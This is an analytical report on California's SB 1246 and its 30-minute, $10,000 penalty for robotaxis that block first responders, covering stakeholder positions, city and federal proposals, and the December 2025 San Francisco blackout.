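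An opponent in the New York Post story warned that putting permits at risk after three violations, as the March draft proposed, could amount to a "de-facto ban". That overstated the clause, since the state would have had to hold a formal hearing and could have reduced the fleet instead of imposing a full suspension. But three violations is a very low threshold for a large fleet. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's vehicles stopped more than 1,500 times for two minutes or longer. If even a few of those stops had lasted more than five minutes, Waymo would have passed the threshold in one night, and its permits would then have depended on how lenient the agencies were.

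### What AVIA asked for in July

At the July 1 hearing, AVIA's lobbyist, Sarah Boot, summarized the group's case in five objections. The enacted law resolved two of them fully and the other three partly.

| AVIA's objection on July 1 | What the enacted law does | Did AVIA get what it wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| The bill regulates vehicle design | Drops the override requirement for vehicles with manual controls, but keeps requirements for vehicles without them | In part |
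| Cities could enforce DMV permits | Limits cities' suits to the duty to send technicians and the 30-minute penalty | Yes |
| Tow companies need at least 50 employees | Also accepts contractors that use tow operators with a public agency agreement | Mostly |
| A "fleetwide" failure could mean two or three vehicles | Requires a "substantial number" of vehicles in one local jurisdiction | Yes |
| Companies could pay for delays they cannot control | Lets the court consider such circumstances | In part |

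On fleetwide failures, the committee's staff had agreed with AVIA that dispatchers could receive too many notifications about minor incidents. The final wording avoids this, although companies and cities may disagree about how many vehicles count as "substantial".

The change for tow companies is awkward. Read literally, the law accepts a contractor that hires a tow operator, but it is unclear whether a robotaxi company could hire a small tow firm directly. A court would probably not penalize a company for doing so if the vehicle was gone in ten minutes, but a careful company may still use a contractor.

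The last objection was the only one about the 30-minute penalty itself. "We understand that. We accept that," Boot said of the penalty, but asked for an exception. AVIA thought a company should owe nothing if it sends help immediately and the technician cannot get through because of closed roads or severe congestion.

An automatic exception would have been too generous. Closed roads and heavy traffic are common in emergencies, so companies could have invoked it in many of the cases the penalty is meant for. The enacted version leaves the decision to a judge, who can distinguish a technician stuck behind a police cordon from a company that had nobody on duty within 20 miles. This gives companies less certainty but more reason to put technicians close to their vehicles.

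The negotiations also removed a provision that could have strengthened the penalty. Cortese told the committee that he and the opponents had agreed to drop a requirement that companies notify emergency dispatchers immediately, much as a car with OnStar can report a crash. The enacted law requires such notice only for fleetwide failures. When a single robotaxi blocks an engine, dispatchers may not find out until someone calls them, which can delay the start of the 30 minutes.

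### Commentary after the final vote

On September 9, after the Legislature's last vote but before Newsom's signature, Steven Greenhut defended Waymo in *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, an op-ed for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government. The CPUC had just allowed Waymo to expand into 12 more counties, for a total of 18, and Greenhut saw no real downside. He cited a July report from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's driverless vehicles had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

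That is a strong argument for letting robotaxis on the road, but it has little bearing on the penalty, because a robotaxi can block a fire station for an hour without affecting crash statistics. The expansion makes the question of technicians more pressing, because the CPUC's approval includes rural roads, where help will often be further away.

Greenhut also wrote that many legislators are allied with transportation unions that see AVs as a threat to their members' jobs. This claim has some merit in the case of SB 1246. Its sponsor, SEIU California, argued that the new jobs AV companies create should be in the United States because the vehicles replace American drivers. However, the Legislature did not extend that demand to remote assistants, and the 30-minute penalty does not protect drivers' jobs.

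Waymo's vehicles blocked streets during the December blackout. Greenhut called such problems normal growing pains and credited the company with fixing this one through updated software and new service protocols. Waymo made those changes before Newsom signed the bill, so they are not evidence that the penalty has changed how the company operates.

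## How firefighters, police and unions responded

Firefighter, police and labor groups supported SB 1246 in the spring, when it would have required a technician on the scene within ten minutes. Most still supported it in September, after that deadline had been dropped and the $10,000 penalty applied only after 30 minutes. None appears to have objected publicly to the 30-minute threshold. Their last recorded positions date from the weeks before Newsom signed the bill on September 30.

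### The supporters

California Professional Firefighters (CPF), whose lobbyist Meagan Subers testified for the bill, speaks for about 37,000 firefighters and paramedics. Its briefing book for members, *Daniel A. Terry Legislative Conference* (2025), describes it as an affiliate of the state labor federation with roughly 180 local unions. Stalled robotaxis block its members, who also belong to the labor movement that critics hold responsible for the bill.

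The California Association of Highway Patrolmen, which represents highway patrol officers, was on the June, July and September lists of supporters. The committee analyses that list the association don't give its reasons.

The California Police Chiefs Association supported the bill before legislators weakened it. Its lobbyist spoke in support on April 7, when the ten-minute deadline was still in the text, according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026). The association was missing from the June and July lists, probably because it hadn't registered its position with the two Assembly committees. Senator Dave Cortese's office named it as a supporter when the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

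None of these lists includes a fire chiefs' association. But Adam Wood, who spoke for San Francisco's firefighters' union at a hearing on March 24, said the fire department's commanders had joined the union in asking companies for a manual override.

### How much time a crew can spare

Wood retired in 2024 after 29 years in the San Francisco Fire Department. In CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026), the transcript of the March hearing, he said that a crew can't fill a fire hose with water if a robotaxi parks on it while it's empty. He also said that if a robotaxi stops outside a firehouse door, the engine inside can't respond at all.

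Cortese asked how soon a crew would need the operator's cooperation if someone were trapped, and Wood said less than five minutes after the crew arrived. He was talking about reaching a patient in or under a vehicle, not clearing a street. By that estimate, a technician who arrives after 25 minutes would be of little use to the patient.

Cortese also recalled that ambulances in San Jose had about eight and a half minutes to reach a call under their contract, and that the provider wasn't paid if it missed the limit. Wood agreed this was about right. So a robotaxi could delay an ambulance for more than three times the allowed response time before the $10,000 penalty applied.

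The patient wouldn't necessarily wait that long. Senator Kelly Seyarto, who has worked as a first responder, said dispatchers can send the next closest crew by another route, and firefighters who can't get into a vehicle will cut it open. Sending a second crew works well when an engine is blocked on its way to a call and another is free, but it helps less when a robotaxi has parked on the hose at a fire or boxed in an ambulance with a patient on board, as Wood said had happened in San Francisco.

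Brandon Sanchez, a deputy chief in San Jose who represented the police chiefs, told the same hearing that a delay of even a few seconds could have serious consequences. He gave no figure for how long officers usually wait. He also said the police weren't opposed to autonomous vehicles, which he thought could reduce crashes caused by drunk, distracted or tired drivers.

Wood claimed more broadly that robotaxis had added to congestion and helped lengthen San Francisco's ambulance response times. He offered no measurements, and said the companies wouldn't disclose their fleet sizes. Even if he is right, the penalty would do little to reduce that congestion, because it applies to robotaxis that block first responders and most robotaxi traffic is moving.

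In April, Senator Tony Strickland, the committee's vice chair, said a tow truck often takes 15 or 20 minutes when an ordinary car breaks down, and reasonably asked why anyone should expect more of a robotaxi. One reason is that an ordinary car usually has a driver, who can put it in neutral and help push. A firefighter who finds an empty robotaxi has to get in or reach someone who can control it.

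### The manual override

Subers told senators in April that firefighters' first request had always been the ability to override a vehicle and move it themselves. A technician was second best, since the crew would still have to wait for someone to arrive.

San Francisco's firefighters wanted an override that worked without a call to the company, and Wood suggested a code or a key fob. Waymo's existing override may not have fully met that request. Sterling Haywood, a San Francisco parking control officer, testified that a colleague had to call customer service before getting into an AV and moving it during Super Bowl weekend.

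Chris Childs, a retired assistant commissioner of the California Highway Patrol, testified against the bill and warned that an override could endanger responders. He said it was often safest to leave a vehicle where it was until a trained tow operator arrived. Subers replied that crews were already approaching stopped vehicles that were still switched on, without knowing why they had stopped or whether they would start moving again, and that an override would let crews rule out further movement.

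When a senator pressed him, Childs said he was mainly thinking of heavy trucks. He said that in almost 28 years he had never seen a police officer move one, but that officers move cars all the time. His warning supports treating trucks differently, but it is a weak reason to deny firefighters control of a robotaxi.

But firefighters weren't eager to do this work. Subers said members had told her, "I don't wanna be triple A," referring to the roadside assistance club. They wanted to be able to move a vehicle when waiting was dangerous, but otherwise wanted the company to deal with it.

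### What the groups got

The table compares the groups' main requests, including provisions of the March draft that they supported, with the enacted law.

| Request | Main supporters | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| An override that responders can use themselves | Firefighters | No new requirement for vehicles with manual controls; for others, remote staff must be able to put the vehicle in neutral, move it or turn it off |
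| A technician on the scene within ten minutes | SEIU, firefighters | Immediate dispatch, with "reasonable" arrival times in DMV guidelines |
| A $10,000 fine for any interference with an emergency | SEIU, firefighters | Up to $10,000, only after 30 minutes from the request |
| Standard training on AVs | Police chiefs | State guidelines and approval for operators' training; voluntary courses for police |
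| Remote staff based in the United States | SEIU | Remote drivers only |
| A limit on vehicles per remote worker | SEIU | None |

The police chiefs came closest to getting what they wanted, partly because they had asked for less. Sanchez called for rapid responses and clear authority to enforce the law, but didn't propose a number of minutes. He also complained that officers didn't know whom to cite when a car had no driver. AB 1777's notices of noncompliance largely resolve that problem.

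Firefighters lost the most, because the final law doesn't require the override that was their top priority. They also lost a proposal for companies to alert dispatchers as soon as a single vehicle got into trouble. In March, both Wood and Sanchez had said that responders generally had to make the first call. Wood thought an automatic alert would be very helpful if it got vehicles moved sooner, but he doubted that a system triggered by crashes would catch most cases, because the robotaxis in his examples had typically frozen without crashing.

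The promise of a technician weakened between two of Senator Dave Cortese's press releases. *No Driver, No Oversight?*, issued in April, promised first responders a guaranteed contact at the scene within ten minutes. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, issued after the final vote, still promised a contact at the scene but no longer gave a time.

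As early as April 7, Cortese said he was open to changing the ten-minute limit. He was answering Childs, who said he had often needed longer than that to reach emergencies with his lights and siren on. But Cortese added that few emergency services were allowed ten minutes themselves. That comparison is slightly unfair to the companies, because cities have spent decades building fire stations and staffing ambulances to meet their targets. Still, Childs's experience doesn't show that 20 or 30 minutes would be too short.

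### Why nobody objected to 30 minutes

The supporters may have accepted the threshold to get a bill passed, but none of them appears to have said so. They had good reason to compromise, because they risked getting nothing if they insisted on the March version of SB 1246. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation, an earlier Cortese bill, which would have let local governments decide whether to allow robotaxi services, stalled in that committee in 2024.

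SEIU also stood to gain from the weaker bill. On July 1, after the committee introduced the threshold, SEIU lobbyist Matt Lege called sending technicians a basic step toward making companies responsible for their own vehicles. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Communications and Conveyance* (2026), he said police, firefighters and parking officials shouldn't be acting as roadside assistance.

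For the union's members, the duty to send a technician may matter more than the $10,000 penalty. Haywood, an SEIU member who has been a parking officer for 18 years, described four AVs lining up in a blocked lane near San Francisco's Moscone Center. Such a line wouldn't incur the $10,000 penalty unless it affected an emergency or police operation, but parking officers will be able to make a request for a technician, backed by the $5,000 penalty.

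The union's public statements made the bill sound stricter than it was, given its 30-minute allowance. After the Assembly vote, SEIU 1021 published *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer*, in which its president, Theresa Rutherford, called for standards to ensure that AVs "never get in the way of first responders". David Green, who leads another SEIU local, praised the bill for giving responders authority "when every second matters".

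### Where the remote jobs should be

Critics of SB 1246 suspected that protecting jobs was a large part of its purpose. Steven Greenhut had made a similar charge about legislators allied with transportation unions. The suspicion was reasonable, but the unions were fairly open about wanting to protect both jobs and safety. The Teamsters (2024) had promoted two earlier AV bills as protection for "good union jobs and public safety." At least seven rideshare drivers, who compete with robotaxis, spoke in support of SB 1246 on April 7.

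SEIU gave two reasons for keeping remote work in the United States. The economic reason was that the new jobs should make up for the driving jobs AVs replace. This is a coherent position on trade and employment, but it is unrelated to how quickly a fire engine can get through.

The safety argument was about latency, the delay in the connection. Missy Cummings, an autonomous vehicle researcher at George Mason University, told senators in March that people in the Philippines were controlling vehicles in California and that the delay made this unsafe. Lege argued in July that the problem would be worse at freeway speeds. Both arguments are persuasive for remote drivers but much weaker for Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who the company says are all remote assistants.

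The enacted law covers only remote drivers, which is about the right scope for safety. As a result, SEIU won very few of the jobs it wanted, at least at Waymo.

The staffing ratio would have created far more work. With all 3,000 of Waymo's vehicles on the road, one remote worker for every three would have meant 1,000 people on duty, compared with about 70 in practice. Even the later ratio of one to five would have required 600. The bill lost both the ratio and the rule on where assistants work, but SEIU kept sponsoring it, which is decent evidence that the union also cared about who clears the streets.

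The 50-technician minimum for outside firms, which the enacted law loosened, looks more like a jobs measure than a safety measure. The Committee on Communications and Conveyance noted that the minimum could spur local employment.

### The missing Teamsters

Teamsters California spoke in support of the bill on April 7 and was on the June 22 list of supporters. It was not on the July 1 list or in Cortese's announcement after the final vote. The union doesn't appear to have explained why, and it was never listed as an opponent.

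The lists don't reliably show who had changed sides. The Teamsters may not have registered again. The state conference of the Amalgamated Transit Union also dropped off the list on July 1, but it returned later that summer. SMART's Transportation Division, a rail and transit union, was still listed on July 1 but not in Cortese's final announcement.

They may also have lost interest because SB 1246 did little about driverless trucks, their main concern. When their legislative director, Shane Gusman, testified in March, he talked mostly about driverless trucks weighing up to 80,000 pounds and the DMV's plan to allow them on public roads. Newsom had vetoed one of the bills the union backed in 2024, which would have required a human safety operator in heavy AVs. SB 1246 would only have required sending a technician after a truck got stuck, and the DMV had opened the way for driverless trucks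 in April.

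## How city officials responded

The two city organizations on record about SB 1246, the League of California Cities and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, supported it. Other local officials wanted more than the right to sue that SB 1246 gives them. San Diego's council asked that cities be allowed to decide whether robotaxis may operate, and a San Francisco supervisor proposed a local fee for delaying emergency crews. As of early December 2026, no city appears to have announced preparations to enforce the 30-minute penalty.

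### Why the League of California Cities backed the bill

The League, which lobbies for city governments, argued for SB 1246 on August 19, while the bill was awaiting a vote in the full Assembly. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026), League transportation lobbyist Damon Conklin pointed out that existing law didn't require companies to help at the scene, so local emergency crews could have to do the work. He expected the bill to keep taxpayers from paying to move stalled vehicles.

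Cities also stood to gain money and some independence. Senator Dave Cortese's office said penalties would be "returned to local jurisdictions". Cities can also sue on their own, without first persuading the DMV or the CPUC to act. Conklin's article mentions the penalty but neither of these advantages, although its title says the bill "empowers cities".

The argument about taxpayers is sound for the duty to send technicians, because the city spends little when the company's own technician drives the vehicle away. It is weaker for the 30-minute penalty, which doesn't let the city recover the cost of firefighters' time if they spend 20 minutes pushing a robotaxi out of the way.

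Conklin's own figures also suggest that moving vehicles is a small part of the cost. During the December 2025 blackout in San Francisco, more than 60 stalled vehicles needed moving, but first responders moved them only twice. The city probably lost more from dispatchers waiting on the phone and crews taking longer routes, and SB 1246 doesn't reimburse cities for either.

The League was not on the Assembly Committee on Transportation's list of supporters for June 22, the day the committee added the 30-minute threshold, though it may not have registered by then. Its August article describes the threshold without objecting to it.

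### What San Francisco's transportation authority wanted

The SFCTA's board, which consists of the city's supervisors, voted 9–0 on July 28 to support the bill and seek amendments, with two members absent. According to SFCTA's *Resolution No. 27-01* (2026), the agency wanted the public to see companies' emergency response data every quarter. At the time, the bill required companies to show the data to the DMV and the CPUC only on request.

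The Authority got roughly half of this, since the reports will be quarterly but the public will see only summary statistics. These could show that a company's technicians are slow on average, but San Francisco won't be able to use them to check whether the company and the fire captain recorded the same arrival time on a particular night. A city attorney would want to know that before suing.

The board also endorsed the right to sue over operators' permits, which the Legislature later removed.

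After Newsom signed the bill, SFCTA published a short summary on October 6 that could mislead a city planning to use the law. The company's remote staff keep control of the vehicles, but the summary says companies must enable "remote vehicle shutdown or movement by emergency officials", which suggests that officials will operate the controls themselves. The summary also presents legal action as an addition to the fines, although a city can collect the fines only by suing.

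Staff planned to update the board about the law on November 10. No record of what they said has been found, so the October summary is the Authority's last known interpretation of the law.

### Connie Chan's proposed fee

In July 2026, San Francisco Supervisor Connie Chan was already working on a local charge for companies whose AVs impede an emergency response or cause a false emergency report, such as a 911 call about an unresponsive passenger who turns out to be asleep. Chan described the charge as a "cost recovery fee", though the headline of ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) calls it a fine.

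| | Chan's proposed fee | State penalty |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Impeding an emergency response or causing a false emergency report | Obstructing or interfering with an emergency or police operation |
| Time threshold | None announced | More than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician |
| Amount | None announced; meant to recover the city's costs | Up to $10,000 per vehicle |
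| How the city collects | Not announced | A lawsuit |
| Start date | Chan's office hoped for late 2026 | July 1, 2028 |

The fee's main appeal is that it could cover short delays. Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department told ABC7 that any blockage matters. He described fire engines nose to nose with a Waymo that had detected their sirens and stopped. A crew might get past in three minutes, long before the state penalty could apply, but that delay can matter a great deal to someone in cardiac arrest.

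However, a fee that only recovers costs would probably be small for a delay that short. A few minutes of an engine crew's wages are a trivial expense for Waymo, and the harm to the patient isn't a cost to the city. The city would have to count staff time generously, or charge for many incidents, before the fee gave a company much reason to change.

State law may not allow it anyway. Section 21 of the Vehicle Code bars cities from regulating matters the code covers, or charging fines or fees for violations, unless the code expressly allows it. San Francisco ran into this problem in May 2023, when Chan asked the city attorney for an earlier piece of legislation and The San Francisco Standard (2023) described the supervisors' power over AVs as "hamstrung by state law".

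SB 1246 doesn't help local governments much, because it only preserves whatever other enforcement powers they already had. By putting a penalty for blocking first responders into the Vehicle Code, it may even strengthen a company's argument that the subject is for the state to regulate.

Chan's best answer would be that the fee pays for emergency services and doesn't regulate driving. This is fairly convincing for false reports, since an unnecessary 911 call costs the city money however well the vehicle drove. It is less convincing for a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine, because how vehicles drive around fire engines is a traffic matter. The part about false reports therefore seems more likely to survive a lawsuit if the proposal becomes law.

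On July 28, Chan was still drafting the legislation and pressing for a full account of how AVs had affected emergencies, according to The Voice of San Francisco (2026). No later news of the proposal has turned up, including news of any amount or time threshold.

### Mayor Lurie and the Mullin bill

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, has preferred to ask for better standards. Pho (2026) recalled in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* that Lurie came into office promoting the city's technology companies and in 2025 welcomed Waymo onto Market Street, which is closed to most cars. Asked in July about vehicles blocking emergency crews, he said the companies "need to do better" but had improved and were always working with the city.

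After robotaxis added to gridlock on July 4, San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie told California's transportation secretary in a letter that the state's rules were inadequate for major incidents. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), he asked for a manual override that works, more openness from companies around big events, and proof that their systems can handle large incidents. Those requests are mostly about preventing blockages, and Lurie doesn't appear to have taken a public position on SB 1246 or its penalty.

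On July 28, San Francisco's mayor backed a federal bill by Representative Kevin Mullin, a Democrat whose district includes part of the city. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, called this a notable step for a mayor who had celebrated Waymo's growth. Fire chief Dean Crispen, transportation director Julie Kirschbaum, and Myrna Melgar, who chairs the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, also supported the bill.

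The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (2026) would require companies to:

- give local agencies a detailed emergency response guide and a short rescue sheet for crews at the scene, before operating in an area
- answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds, at any hour
- obey a geofence notice within two minutes, except to drive a vehicle out of the closed area
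- follow emergency orders that a human driver would have to follow
- meet new federal standards for how responders can communicate with a company and move, disable or tow its vehicles

A geofence notice could last up to 72 hours, and officials could renew it if the hazard continued. That would suit a wildfire or a street festival better than a single stuck vehicle.

The hotline requirement would take effect within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and the geofence requirement within 180 days. The Secretary of Transportation would have two years to write standards for moving and towing vehicles, and companies would have another year to comply, with a possible extra year for vehicles already on the road. Even if the bill had become law on the day Mullin announced it, companies might not have had to meet those standards until July 2029, a year after SB 1246 becomes operative.

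The bill sets no deadline for clearing a blocked street and doesn't require anyone to go to the vehicle. A company that answered the phone in ten seconds might owe nothing under the hotline rule, even if its vehicle then blocked an ambulance for an hour. The bill would enforce its main duties through existing federal civil penalties of up to $21,000 per violation before inflation adjustments (section 30165 of title 49). That maximum is more than twice California's, but the money would go to the federal government.

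The bill would add little in San Francisco at first. GrowSF, a local political group, wrote in *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026) that it largely mirrors the California rules that took effect in July. Crispen said in ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026): "A lot of these things are already in place in San Francisco." Cities in states without such rules would gain far more.

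Waymo endorsed Mullin's federal bill four weeks after giving its position on SB 1246 as "oppose unless amended", probably because the federal bill would mean fewer changes for the company. Officials told ABC7 that Waymo already did much of what the federal bill would require. SB 1246 would require it to keep technicians ready and would expose it to lawsuits from cities.

Mullin's bill has no clause overriding state law, so San Francisco's leaders could support it without obviously putting California's penalty at risk. But if the current Congress ends in early January 2027 without passing it, Mullin will have to introduce it again.

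### Los Angeles, San Diego, San Jose and Sacramento

Officials in Southern California have mostly complained that they have no say over where robotaxis operate. In a November 2023 letter to the CPUC quoted by California Insider, Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass wrote that cities like hers had "little to no input" and were already seeing significant harm. No statement by Bass on SB 1246 was found, so the three-year-old letter is the latest available record of her position.

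A motion before the Los Angeles County Board of Supervisors supported SB 915, Cortese's unsuccessful 2024 bill on local control, and compared it to the rules for taxis, which already need local permission. The comparison is good because passengers use robotaxis and taxis in the same way and both take up the same curb space.

San Diego's council made a similar request on September 14, two weeks after SB 1246 passed. It voted unanimously to urge the state to let cities decide "if and how" driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). Jobs were probably part of the motive. KPBS's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Councilmembers Sean Elo-Rivera and Marni von Wilpert had planned to appear with transportation workers and labor leaders that afternoon. Trevellyan's *San Diego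 City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026) noted that blocked first responders were also part of the background.

Local permits could do more about slow responses than the penalty does. A city could require a company to station technicians within 15 minutes of every neighborhood it serves, and refuse permission if it didn't. But a company serving a metropolitan area might need permission from dozens of cities, and a robotaxi could be legal on only one side of a street. SB 1246 avoids that problem by setting one rule for the whole state, but cities have to wait for something to go wrong before they can act.

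We found no position on the penalty from the city governments of San Jose or Sacramento. San Jose's deputy police chief spoke only for the police chiefs' association.

No city official appears to have argued publicly that fining robotaxi companies is unwise. Lurie's attitude comes closest to that view, since he likes the technology and prefers to work with the companies. San Francisco's fire department collects reports of blockages and discusses them with the companies, and a reasonable argument for Lurie's approach is that they may be less frank in those meetings if they expect the city to sue. But a city can keep talking to a company about ordinary incidents and sue over the worst ones.

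### What a city would have to record

To win the $10,000 penalty, a city has to prove what happened at the start and end of the 30 minutes and what the vehicle was blocking in between.

| Fact | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The time, who made it, how, and that they asked for a technician | The 30 minutes start here |
| The vehicle | Operator, license plate, and whether it was in commercial service | The penalty covers only AVs operating as commercial vehicles |
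| The emergency | Incident number, which crew the vehicle affected, and how | The law doesn't define obstruction or interference |
| The clearance | The time the vehicle stopped being in the way | At 30 minutes or less, the city can't seek the $10,000 |

Suppose a fire captain writes, "Blocked by Waymo at 2:10. Called company. Clear at 2:55." That describes a 45-minute blockage, but it might be useless in court because it doesn't show whether or when the captain asked for a technician. "Asked hotline for technician at 2:12, clear at 2:55" would show that the blockage lasted 43 minutes after the request.

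If the captain makes the request through the vehicle's voice device instead of a dispatcher, the only recording may belong to the company, so repeating the request over the fire department's radio would be wise. Firefighters can also report a blockage by scanning a QR code on a Waymo, but Elias said this works only some of the time. Scanning the code may not start the 30 minutes, because the law refers to requests made through the hotline or the voice device.

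Cities already have some of the relevant records. A police notice of noncompliance would help identify the vehicle, and dispatch records should show what the emergency was and which crews responded. The record most likely to be missing is the time the robotaxi moved, because a delayed crew has more urgent work to do than write it down.

San Francisco is probably the best prepared, though not because of SB 1246. Elias told ABC7 that the fire department had been documenting AV incidents for years and had 31 internal reports, each written by an officer and sent to a deputy chief. The reports are meant for meetings with the companies, and it is unclear whether they include the times a court would need. Thirty-one reports over several years is also a small number, and only blockages that lasted more than 30 minutes after a request would have qualified for the penalty.

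Cities have about 19 months to prepare. San Francisco's fire department could start by adding the request and clearance times to the reports its officers already write.

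## The December 2025 blackout measured against the penalty

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's robotaxis stalled at intersections. They blocked at least three emergency crews and delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. Even if SB 1246 had been in force, the city's published records would have supported at most two $10,000 penalties, and possibly none.

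### Why the vehicles stopped

Waymo (2026) described the evening in a CPUC filing on January 30. Its vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and they wait for the reply. Replies are usually quick, but at about 5 p.m. requests began to arrive much faster than normal, and some vehicles sat waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park its vehicles or return them to the depot.

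Dark traffic lights may not explain every stop. A taxi driver who wrote to the CPUC for SFTWA, a drivers' group, said many Waymos had backed up near the Broadway Tunnel on a stretch controlled by a stop sign. The driver also reported seeing Waymos stay out of congested intersections even when there was room to enter.

The filing also says the vehicles had no notable trouble in the first hours of the outage, but the city's records suggest otherwise. Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo blocking traffic, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed for the city's fire, police and emergency management departments. Dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline at around 3 p.m. The city received most reports of stuck vehicles between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides.

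Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times in about five hours and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the other 30 averaged less than three and a half minutes each. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that the caller waited 53 minutes before reaching anyone, but SFMTA wrote only that most of the 53 minutes was spent on hold. The city's 911 center was also receiving about 40% more calls than on an average day.

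According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation, Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the company get its vehicles off the streets. He had already had to intervene once that year, on June 8, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five hotline calls without an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after Lurie sent a text message.

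### What the figure of 1,593 counts

Waymo at first wouldn't say how many vehicles had stalled. At a CPUC conference on January 9, its representative cited trade secrets and admitted only that vehicles had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances," according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, the company disclosed that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

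Many people have since confused the number of stops with the number of vehicles. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) described "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and SFCTA also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Only 829 were in the area, so they stopped about twice each on average, though some probably stopped many times and others not at all. Waymo hasn't said how many different vehicles stopped. Conklin, writing for the League of California Cities, correctly said that vehicles had stalled over 1,500 times.

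The number of stops is a rough guide to the harm. The CPUC's definition covers stops of at least two minutes in which a vehicle can't proceed without outside help. Waymo said the total might include vehicles caught in a congested merge or waiting behind another stationary car, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether help had been necessary. The total also counts a two-minute wait the same as a two-hour blockage.

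More than 96% of the stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, though a vehicle counted in that figure could have blocked a street for 45 minutes first. Someone had to retrieve the rest, including some that had parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks had made 62 retrievals. SFCTA put the total at 63 or more, and SFMTA assumed it could be as high as 64.

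Waymo knew of two vehicles that first responders had moved. City staff documented at least four such incidents and suspected there were more.

### What Waymo changed, and what the city still wanted

By the time of its January filing, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It could also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the vehicles more context and reduces the confirmations they need. At a city hearing on March 2, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response program, said the company had also updated its software, changed how its operations team handles outages, and improved its staffing for major incidents. He couldn't say how many people it had added. SFCTA noted that Waymo had also given hotline staff more training and begun sorting problems by priority.

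These changes address the backlog and should make a repeat of that evening much less likely. They would help less after an earthquake, when vehicles might lose their data connection or be blocked by rubble. More technicians would help in all of these cases, but Waymo doesn't mention adding any in its filing.

Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission to address. The city disagreed and asked the state to require emergency plans suited to the size of each company's fleet, with exercises to test them, and to make companies disclose where their vehicles stop and for how long. Waymo treats that information as confidential in its quarterly reports to the CPUC. At the March hearing, its representatives again declined to say how long disabled vehicles had blocked traffic. A city would need that information to claim the 30-minute penalty.

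### The three blocked crews

San Francisco's fire dispatch records show three incidents in which Waymo vehicles got in the way of crews. The table applies the 30-minute clock to each.

| Incident | Request to Waymo | Last recorded time | Could the $10,000 penalty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at the PG&E substation | None recorded | None; firefighters moved the vehicle themselves | Almost certainly not |
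| Ambulance near Natoma and 7th Streets | 5:28 p.m., to relocate the vehicle | 5:55 p.m., asking when a field team would arrive | Possibly |
| Fire near Grant Avenue | 5:43 p.m., a call to have the vehicle removed | 5:53 p.m., dispatcher still on hold | Unknown |

The ambulance incident is the city's best case. Under the law, the 30 minutes start at the request, so the vehicle would have had to be in the way until after 5:58 p.m. for the penalty to apply. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) described the penalty as covering vehicles that block first responders for more than 30 minutes, a description that a 40-minute delay would easily meet.

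Dispatchers sent the ambulance at 5:14. It met the stalled Waymo before the 5:28 call, but the city's filing doesn't give the exact time. If the ambulance was stuck for the full 40 minutes starting at 5:17, it got free at 5:57, within 30 minutes of the call, and Waymo would have owed nothing. If the 40 minutes started at 5:20, it got free at 6:00, and the city could have sought $10,000.

The wording of the call also matters. At 5:28 the caller asked Waymo to relocate the vehicle, which a remote assistant might have been able to do. The first recorded mention of a field team was at 5:55. If a judge took that as the first request for a technician, the 30 minutes would have run until 6:25, and the ambulance was probably free by 6:08 at the latest. Dispatchers had no reason in 2025 to ask specifically for a technician, but they will under SB 1246.

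A Waymo completely blocked Grant Avenue and delayed a unit on its way to a working fire. The city had already messaged AV companies at 5:32 and 5:37 to tell them to avoid the area, but it did not request a technician in those messages. The city's account ends at 5:53, ten minutes after the call, so it doesn't show whether the vehicle was still there at 6:13, the 30-minute mark.

There may have been other cases. The city found 42 separate reported incidents involving AVs that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and about eight of the 42 mentioned emergency services. If all eight had involved one qualifying vehicle each, the maximum penalty would have been $80,000. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Supervisor Bilal Mahmood pointed out fire trucks stuck behind Waymos in a video at the March hearing. But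 a mention of emergency services doesn't prove that a crew was blocked, and a video clip is rarely long enough to show that a blockage lasted 30 minutes.

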